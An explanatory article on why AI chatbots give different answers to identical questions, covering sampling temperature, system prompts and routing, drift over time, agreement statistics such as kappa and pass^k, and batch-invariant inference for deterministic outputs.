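# How consistently deployed AI chatbots answer the same question, and how their answers drift over time

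## What it means to ask a chatbot the same question twice

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compose a new answer each time someone submits a question, so the same words can get different answers on different days, or within the same minute. Some of this variation comes from randomness that the designers build in. Answers also vary because the companies that run the chatbots change the software behind a product's name, and they do not always tell users.

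A hypothetical user feels tightness in the chest and asks a chatbot whether they need emergency care. The chatbot advises calling an ambulance. Doubting this, the user pastes the same sentence into a new chat, and the chatbot answers that the cause is probably muscular and a doctor's appointment will do. A week later the tightness returns, the user pastes the sentence again, and the chatbot again advises calling an ambulance. The user cannot tell from the screen whether the answers varied by chance, because the chatbot was updated during the week, or because a memory feature carried something over from the earlier chats.

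### What stands between the question and the answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large network of numerical weights fixed by training. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) explain in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* that the drawn token becomes part of the text on which the next step depends. An answer that happens to begin with "Call" will continue quite differently from one that begins with "Chest pain often". A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, though repeated answers can still differ.

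A chat product adds several more layers around the model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider (or a company building on the provider's model) places before the user's message. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and the company revises it from time to time. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core text, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is on. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about this in September 2026 and got a description of extra blocks for memory, past chats and web search, which follow the core prompt depending on what the user has enabled. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic discloses.

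Web search and memory also give the model text that the user never typed. If a search brings up a hospital's advice page one week and a fitness blog the next, the model works from different material even though the question is the same. A stored note that the user has a heart condition would rightly change the advice too.

The same question may also reach different models because of routing, the choice of which model handles a request. In mid-2026 ChatGPT could pass a question from its fast Instant model to a slower Thinking model, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might see no sign of this when the reasoning was brief. OpenAI has since stopped this switching for complex requests on the paid Plus and Pro plans, but ChatGPT can still change models automatically for safety. According to OpenAI's December 2026 help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also continue with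 another model once a user reaches a usage limit. The menu entry "Latest" moves to newer models as they arrive, so a user who picks it both times may get answers from two different models.

### Chat product and API endpoint

Ordinary users reach a model through a chat product (an app or website), where the provider decides most of these matters. Software developers can instead use an API endpoint, an address to which their programs send requests that name a model. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated and fixed version, or it may be an alias that the provider can later point to a new snapshot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the two routes layer by layer. The table below draws on that breakdown and on the providers' pages.

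| Layer | Chat user | API caller |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Picks from the names on the menu, if the plan offers a choice | Names a model, often a dated snapshot |
| System prompt | Can add custom instructions but cannot edit the provider's | Writes one or leaves it out |
| Temperature | No control | Sets it where the provider allows |
| Reasoning effort | Picks a level on some plans | Sets it where the model supports it |
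| Web search and tools | Can switch them off in some products | Off unless the caller asks for them |
| Memory and earlier chats | Can switch them off | Absent unless the caller sends them |
| Hidden routing and experiments on users | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| Exact weights, server scheduling and caching | Cannot see | Cannot see |

The factors in the last two rows limit every outside study of consistency, because even an API caller who fixes the model snapshot, the prompt and the temperature has to rely on the provider's account of what is running.

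Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how much the chat product's extra layers affect consistency. They sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other, covering seven systems and nine sets of test questions, with five runs of each question. (A run is one submission of a prompt in a fresh conversation, together with the answer it gets.) Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface. The gap varied widely. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was under one percentage point, while for GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a test of common-sense sentence completion, agreement fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% in the chat product.

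Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulating system prompts to their API requests to imitate the chat products. Agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat level, so the provider's instructions may well account for much of the lost consistency. The difference in accuracy between the chat products and the API hardly changed. The two may also have used different model weights, which no outsider can check.

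An earlier comparison found a larger gap. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate metaphors on qualities such as familiarity in two separate sessions. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 or higher through the API, but at 0.66 to 0.91 through ChatGPT.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the standard advice to run reliability tests through the API, because web interfaces rarely let a researcher fix the version or temperature, and because memory and custom instructions can contaminate a repeat. This is sound advice for studying a model, but it removes layers of the deployed chatbot that produce some of the variation in what a user with chest pain will read.

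### Repeatability and test-retest reliability

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the reference vocabulary for laboratory measurement, defines repeatability as how closely readings agree under a *repeatability condition of measurement*. This condition includes using the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and repeating the measurement over a short period. For a chatbot, repeatability is the agreement between runs of an identical prompt made close together in time.

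Psychologists assess test-retest reliability by giving the same people a questionnaire on two occasions and checking whether their scores hold. *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures* describes this as measuring the same individual repeatedly, with the same tool and under the same conditions, when nobody expects the individual to have changed. Berchtold (2016), in *Test–retest*, points out that the term covers two ideas: agreement, which is how close a person's two scores are, and reliability, which is how close they are relative to the differences between people.

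When test-retest reliability is applied to a chatbot, the questions take the place of the people tested. It measures how closely the chatbot's answers to the same questions agree on two occasions, relative to how much the answers differ between questions. Suppose a chatbot rates the urgency of fifty symptoms from 1 to 10, and its ratings change by about a point from one week to the next. If the symptoms range from a paper cut to a stroke, their order will stay largely the same, but if all the ratings fall between 6 and 7, the weekly changes will obscure any difference between symptoms.

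Asking a chatbot the same question twice within a few minutes is much like taking two readings from one instrument. With memory off and a fresh conversation, a chatbot is in one respect easier to retest than a person, because it cannot recall its first answer, get bored or improve with practice. Over a week the analogy weakens, because the provider may have replaced the model. JCGM defines *instrumental drift* as a continuous or incremental change in readings that comes from the instrument and not from the thing it measures, as when the spring in a kitchen scale slackens. The scale is still the same scale, but a chatbot update can put a different model with different instructions behind the same name overnight, which is closer to comparing readings from two scales. For comparisons across different measuring systems, JCGM advises stating, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which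 did not, but a chat user usually cannot do this.

The meaning of a changed answer also depends on who is asking. The user in the example is using the chatbot to assess a symptom, so any change in the chatbot either introduces an error or corrects one. An auditor who submits the same questions every week is using them to measure the chatbot itself, so a change after an update is a real change that a good test should detect.

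### Chance, drift and a changed question

A chatbot's model, settings and full input together define a probability distribution over possible answers, and each run draws one answer from it. Tschisgale and Wulff base their argument on this view. Suppose the chatbot recommends emergency care in 80% of runs and an appointment in the other 20%. Two independent runs then give the same advice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so about one in three users who ask twice will get contradictory advice, even though nothing in the system has changed.

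Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a chatbot's answers, beyond run-to-run variation. If the share of runs recommending emergency care falls from 80% to 50%, the chatbot has drifted, whether the share fell over a month or dropped all at once and stayed down (a step change). A change the provider makes without telling users at the time is a silent change. Detecting drift requires a batch of runs on each occasion, since single answers from different weeks often contradict each other even without drift. Pooling runs over a longer period doesn't solve this, because if the distribution changed halfway through, the average describes neither the old system nor the new one.

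A retest requires the same prompt and context. Adding "I am 61" to a question makes it a new one, and much smaller edits can too. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)", and treats consistency across rewordings as separate from test-retest reliability. For a chat product, a workable rule is to hold fixed what the user supplies, which means the wording, attachments, custom instructions and remembered conversations. The provider supplies the model, system prompt and search results. These are part of the system under test, so variation in them counts as variation in the product.

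*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how easily the three get mixed up. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, using fresh temporary chats in their consumer apps. Chance made scores from the same day differ by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, which looks like drift.

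Vasilyev attributes most of the jump in difference between same-day runs and runs a day apart to the order of the 40 items, which changed every day but stayed the same for both runs within a day. One more day of news could hardly alter a verdict on a decision from years before, though Vasilyev notes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from that of the passing day. As the interval grew from one day to 25, the difference rose by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot, whose provider changed the system in the middle of the month.

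### Reliability is not correctness

A chatbot can be perfectly repeatable and still give bad answers, as it would if it told every user with chest pain to take a painkiller and go to bed. Real systems show this to a lesser degree. On a set of difficult knowledge questions in the study by Wang and colleagues, the chat version of Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11.6% correctly, and two of its runs had the same result, correct or not, 94.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking answered 61.5% correctly, but its runs matched only 80.7% of the time, so the weaker system looks more dependable by this measure. Part of the difference arises because a system that is seldom correct will mostly match itself by failing twice, and two different wrong answers count as a match.

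Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have had the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested a panel of 30 simulated respondents 20 times on each of 31 models. Twenty-three models matched or exceeded the published test-retest figure for human respondents. This shows that those models answered consistently, but it doesn't show that they answered as people would.

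Giving inconsistent answers to a question limits a chatbot's accuracy, though consistent answers can still be wrong. If two answers to a yes-or-no question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a chatbot that recommends an ambulance in 80% of runs cannot be right more than 80% of the time on that question.

Over longer intervals, a fall in agreement can reflect an improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice about a symptom in 5% of runs, and an update raises that to 95%. Two runs of the same version agree 90.5% of the time, but a run from before the update agrees with a run from after it only 9.5% of the time. An update that lowered the share of right advice from 95% to 5% would produce the same agreement rates, so the answers must be compared with the correct one to show whether the chatbot got better or worse.

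## How agreement between repeated answers is measured

If a question has two possible answers and the chatbot gives the more common one with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², as in the earlier ambulance example. The probability that k runs all give the more common answer is pᵏ. At p = 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time, and ten runs all match only about 35% of the time.

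| Share of runs giving the common answer | 2 runs all match | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 68% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Even if a chatbot never changes, the percentage of questions it answers consistently depends on how many times each question is asked. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* counts a model as having poor repeatability if fewer than 90% of its answers are identical over two attempts. A chatbot that gives its most common answer 95% of the time on every yes-or-no question would just pass. Over ten attempts, the same chatbot's answers would all match on only 60% of the questions. Health studies vary widely in how many times they ask each question. *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition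 to Assess Stability* (Zhu, Mou and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that asked each question once, one that asked three times and one that asked 250 times.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that match. Its advantage is that its expected value stays the same however many runs there are. It also works for questions with more than two possible answers, where the expected value is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For example, answers with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% give an expected agreement of 44%.

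Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rescale pairwise agreement for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. At p = 0.9, the score is 0.64 and pairwise agreement is 82%, so the same behaviour looks much less consistent on the rescaled measure. They estimate p from five runs, which slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Five runs can never split evenly between success and failure, and an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

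All these formulas assume the runs are independent. Lin warns that some systems store an answer and return it when the same query arrives again, in which case perfect agreement gives no information about the model.

A model's total score can stay stable while its individual answers change. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) points out that an average accuracy of 0.5 can come from a model that always gets the same half of the questions right, or from one with a 50% chance on every question. On yes-or-no questions, pairwise agreement would be 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, the now superseded GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on five attempts at the same 335 questions, yet between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt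 to the next.

### Cohen's kappa and its trap

If a chatbot labels nearly every symptom "urgent", two runs will usually match even if the labels have nothing to do with the symptoms. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

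Suppose someone submits 200 symptom questions twice, and each time the chatbot labels 95% of them urgent. The two sets of labels agree on 93% of the questions. Chance alone would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. If the chatbot had labelled half the questions urgent each time, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86.

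Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or communities, with 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.04. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checking annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067.

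Zec and colleagues recommend a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50%. In the symptom example, AC1 is 0.92. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa. For two labels, this is twice the raw agreement, minus one, which gives 0.86 in the symptom example. These values are not interchangeable, and the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the usual verbal labels for kappa values do not apply to AC1.

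Switching to a coefficient that gives a higher number can hide a real fault. In the symptom example, both runs say "urgent" on 183 questions and "not urgent" on 3, and they disagree on the other 14. The first run labelled ten questions "not urgent", and only three of them kept that label in the second. This suggests that someone the chatbot tells to stay at home will usually get the opposite advice on asking again, though ten questions are too few to be sure. A reader who saw only the 93% raw agreement or the 0.92 coefficient would not expect this. When one label is much more common than the other, it is safer to report the raw agreement, the proportion of each label and the agreement on the rare label separately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does part of this, reporting raw agreement beside kappa because safety labels are often almost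 all "no".

When one chatbot answers many questions repeatedly, kappa can be interpreted as the share of the variation in its labels that comes from differences between the questions. If every question had the same 99% chance of an "urgent" label, kappa would be about zero, even though two runs would agree on about 98% of the questions. Measures for numerical scores depend on the choice of questions in the same way.

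### Splitting scores into question, day and run

When a chatbot rates the urgency of symptoms from 1 to 10, its scores vary between symptoms, between days, and between runs on the same day. Researchers can estimate the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) due to each source if they ask every question several times a day on several days. These variances are called variance components.

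The intraclass correlation is the variance of interest divided by the total variance (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). For a chatbot, that is the question variance divided by the sum of the question, day and run variances.

The standard error of measurement is the square root of the sum of the day and run variances. It gives the typical error of a single score, in the same units as the score. Multiplying it by 1.96 × √2 gives the smallest detectable change. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement error alone would produce a larger difference between two scores only 5% of the time. The √2 appears because both scores contain error. Clinical researchers use the same formulas for human tests. *Modernising tactile acuity assessment*, for example, uses them with differences between observers in place of differences between days.

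The table applies these formulas to one chatbot and two sets of questions.

| | Very different symptoms | Similar symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Question variance | 4 | 0.5 |
| Day variance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Run variance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.71 points | 0.71 points |
| Smallest detectable change | 1.96 points | 1.96 points |

The chatbot is equally noisy in both columns, and the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.50 only because the symptoms in the second set differ less from one another. The correlation matters to a researcher ranking symptoms by urgency, but a user who wants to know how far a score might move tomorrow needs the standard error.

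*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data on how many brands chatbots recommend. The reliability of a five-run average was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. The two figures come from separate studies, so the noise may also have differed, and the second figure is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.52). Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

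Averaging several runs raises the correlation. With four runs a day, the run variance in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the correlation for similar symptoms rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The day variance stays at 0.1, because runs on the same day share whatever was different about that day. But a user normally reads one answer, so the single-run figure is the one that matters. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) found that, for one group of ratings, single-run reliability dropped substantially between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the reliability of four-run averages remained comparable.

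The correlation also has two versions, which can give different results if a provider updates the chatbot between two test days. Suppose the update adds one point to every urgency score. The absolute-agreement version would fall because it counts the shift as error, while the consistency version would stay the same because it ignores a shift that is the same for all questions. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, since a gap between them points to a systematic shift. The absolute-agreement version is better for test-retest reliability, as a user may well act differently on a 7 than on a 6.

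The result also depends on what a study treats as error. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) had language models rate how well second-language learners' replies suited the situation. Repeated runs of the same setup agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.91 to 0.94. When Kishore also counted differences between prompts and models as error, the reliability of scores from one setup was only 0.74, and adding runs improved it less than adding prompts or models. A chat product that sends the same question to different models exposes users to some of this extra variation.

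### Comparing free text

A chatbot usually answers a health question in paragraphs, and its answers to the same question almost never match word for word. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding when two answers give the same advice.

The oldest method is word overlap. Scores such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words or short word sequences that two texts share. "Take 5 mg, not 50 mg" and "Take 50 mg, not 5 mg" contain exactly the same words, so single-word ROUGE gives them a perfect score even though one dose is ten times the other. "Call an ambulance now" and "Phone 999 immediately" give the same advice but share no words, so they score zero. In *MORQA* (2025), the average correlation between ROUGE scores and one set of human ratings of medical answers was less than 0.08.

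Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran each medical case 100 times per prompt and model and averaged the cosine over all pairs of answers. They then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, so that a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.9. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that 90% of the answers agreed.

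Two answers about the same drug with swapped doses use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. One wrong digit affects the result less in a longer answer. Removing filler words before the comparison can make this worse. Shyr and colleagues removed words such as "an" and "the", and some widely used lists of filler words also include "not". The embedding-based BERTScore had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the medical ratings from *MORQA*. Word overlap can also work better than embeddings, as it did when Vasilyev tried to match different chatbots' comments on the same hypothetical reform, perhaps because specific terms carried much of the meaning.

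Claim matching breaks each answer into separate statements and compares the lists. If one answer says to call an ambulance, sit down and avoid driving, and another says to call an ambulance, avoid driving and unlock the front door, they share two of four distinct claims, an overlap of 50%. This method can catch the swapped dose if the extraction step keeps each number with the right drug and any "not". But every claim counts equally, so leaving out the ambulance lowers the overlap no more than leaving out the front door. The extraction can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Żatuchin, who compares lists of brands in this way, had to correct the first version of his paper partly because a test for drift had used a data field that counted the word "Research".

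The fourth option is to have another language model judge whether the answers agree, or mark each one against a list of criteria. Such a grader can recognise that a paraphrase keeps the meaning and that a swapped dose changes it. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with the *MORQA* ratings, which is weak but well above the text-similarity scores. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with physicians on whether medical answers met set criteria. The kappa between model and physicians was 0.42, close to the 0.45 among the physicians, so part of the disagreement comes from the task.

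A grader's average agreement with humans can hide poor agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models graded replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests graders more directly by planting 13 types of error in health answers and checking which the grader detects.

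The grader also adds variation. When Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced their grader with three others, the ranking of the tested chatbots hardly changed, but the scores differed by 0.23 to 0.25 on average. They call this small, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it could be mistaken for drift. Anyone comparing answers over several weeks should therefore use the same grader throughout and have it grade some answers twice to see how much its scores vary.

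For advice where a single detail can cause harm, an overall similarity score is not enough. A better method is to extract the urgency level, drug and dose into fixed fields and require exact matches, with a human checking a sample of the extractions. A grader can then compare the rest of the answer.

### The worst of several runs

Measures that average over all the answers are suitable when variation does little harm. When one bad answer can injure someone, the worst answers matter more, and several measures focus on them.

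*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate twenty solutions and keep the one that works, but a user with chest pain can't tell which of twenty answers is best. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, the model Kimi-K3 scored 93.9% on pass@20 and 17.6% on pass^20. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, so the choice of measure can change how systems rank.

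Pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, only about 2% would have succeeded all eight times, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the c successes. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate is 80% for k = 2, 50% for k = 5 and zero for k = 10. *One Success Isn't Reliability* instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which would give 35% for k = 10 here. A report should state both the formula it uses and the value of k. *Dependable Long-Horizon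 LLM Agents* (2026) adds that Yao and colleagues' formula assumes earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A memory feature in a chat product could break that assumption.

For answers graded on a scale, worst-at-k is the lowest score expected among k runs, averaged over the questions. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.9 on nine of its ten answers to a question and 0.1 on the tenth, while another scores 0.82 every time. Both average 0.82, and the second chatbot's worst-at-k is also 0.82 for any k. The first chatbot's worst-at-5 is 0.5, because half of all possible groups of five answers contain the bad one, and its worst-at-10 is 0.1. OpenAI uses worst-at-k in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it developed with 262 physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third.

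*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the average score of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs that score above a set threshold. A single extreme answer affects this average less than it affects the minimum. The share above the threshold is easy to explain, but it counts a near miss and a dangerous answer as the same kind of failure.

Averages hide rare dangerous answers because the many good ones outweigh them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, giving the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that scores 0.9 in 99% of its runs and a dangerous answer that scores 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.89, and two of its runs agree about 98% of the time, but if 10,000 people ask the question, about 100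 will get the dangerous answer.

Worst-case measures can miss rare failures because they cover only the answers collected in testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, ten runs will include none about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Grading errors can also make a chatbot look worse than it is, because the lowest of many scores may be a mistake. A human should read the worst-scoring answers before anyone concludes that the chatbot is unsafe, and also some of the high-scoring ones, since a grader that overlooks a swapped dose will give that answer a high score.

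## Why identical queries get different answers minutes apart

Identical queries sent a few minutes apart usually reach the same version of a chatbot. The answers can still differ because the software picks tokens partly at random and because tiny rounding errors vary with how busy the server is. Web search, memory and hidden reasoning add more variation.

### Deliberate randomness

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

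pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Here yᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the top token gets a larger share of the probability. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a chatbot answering the question about chest tightness has written "You should", and the only likely next tokens are "call" (an ambulance) and "see" (a doctor). The table gives the probability of "call" when its logit is slightly or much higher than the logit for "see".

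| Temperature | "call" leads by 0.1 | "call" leads by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.3% |
| 0.7 | 53.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A moderate cut in temperature nearly removes chance when one token leads clearly, but it leaves a near tie close to a coin toss.

Each token depends on the text before it, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, the random choice between them can change the rest of the answer. An answer with ten such two-way choices has 1,024 possible versions, although many of them may give the same advice in different words.

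The random numbers used in the draws come from a generator that repeats its sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, adds a random amount determined by the seed to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. The same logits and the same seed therefore always produce the same token, even at a temperature above zero. However, the logits often differ slightly from one run to the next.

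### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Computers store most numbers in a model with only a few significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He adds the same eight numbers in random orders and gets 102 different results, though the true total is zero.

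Horace He shows that varying answers are mostly not caused by the unpredictable order in which the many cores of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) finish their work, although this is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and a model normally needs no operations that depend on which core finishes first. In one exception, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that repeated runs of a compressed model diverged, and traced the problem to the code that unpacks its weights.

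He's own explanation is that answers vary with the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The server would produce the same output again if it received the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports experiments in which the number of neighbouring requests could change a result but their content never did.

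Rounding shifts the logits only slightly, so at temperature zero it changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. Above zero, it has the most effect on tokens with middling probabilities. If one of two tokens has a 50% chance, a shift of 0.01 in its logit changes that chance by about 0.25 percentage points, but at 99% the change is only about 0.01 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation in token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible variation near 0 or 1, across several GPUs, batch sizes and models.

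A long answer is likely to contain a near tie between possible next tokens somewhere. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct. Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the variety came from later splits.

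*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined such splits in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers recorded its answers to 350 requests run one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second so that the server would batch them. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. Once a token differed, most answers differed again almost immediately.

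This comparison counts words, but users care more about whether the conclusion changes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on an SGLang server altered the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). A later section covers whether a busy server also gives worse answers.

Factors other than batch size can also change the order of additions. A server may read a long prompt all at once or in pieces, depending on what else it is doing. It may also reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. A provider with several types of GPU may send the first run to one type and the second to another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* got identical results when it fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Major updates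 to the GPU software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

The remedy in Thinking Machines Lab's article is to make the software batch-invariant, meaning that it adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, in the step where the model uses the earlier text, the software splits that text into pieces of fixed size, whereas the usual method chooses the number of pieces to suit the load. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

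The fixed order is slower because it rules out some ways to keep every core busy. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program, both adopted the method as an option that operators have to switch on. In September 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. That figure came from a small model on a single GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs and found that SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time per token, while vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times. In late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still described the feature as in beta.

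The deterministic modes don't work for every model, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split the prompt, and its use of stored calculations. With vLLM's mode, Llama-3.1-8B's logits matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, both programs' deterministic modes produced mismatches in every type of test, and only 193 to 256 of the 296 comparisons between batches matched, depending on the settings. Gemma3-4B isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so operators should check that list before switching the mode on. However, a mismatch in the last bit of a logit will often leave the text unchanged.

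On a shared server, one request that needs a deterministic answer can also slow down the others. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together and only one needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative generates tokens with the fast method, rechecks them in fixed-size groups, and regenerates the text from the first token that fails the check. It does this extra work only for requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) measured a throughput loss of up to 74% from batch-invariant software. It instead pads batches to a standard shape so that the ordinary fast code adds numbers in the same order each time.

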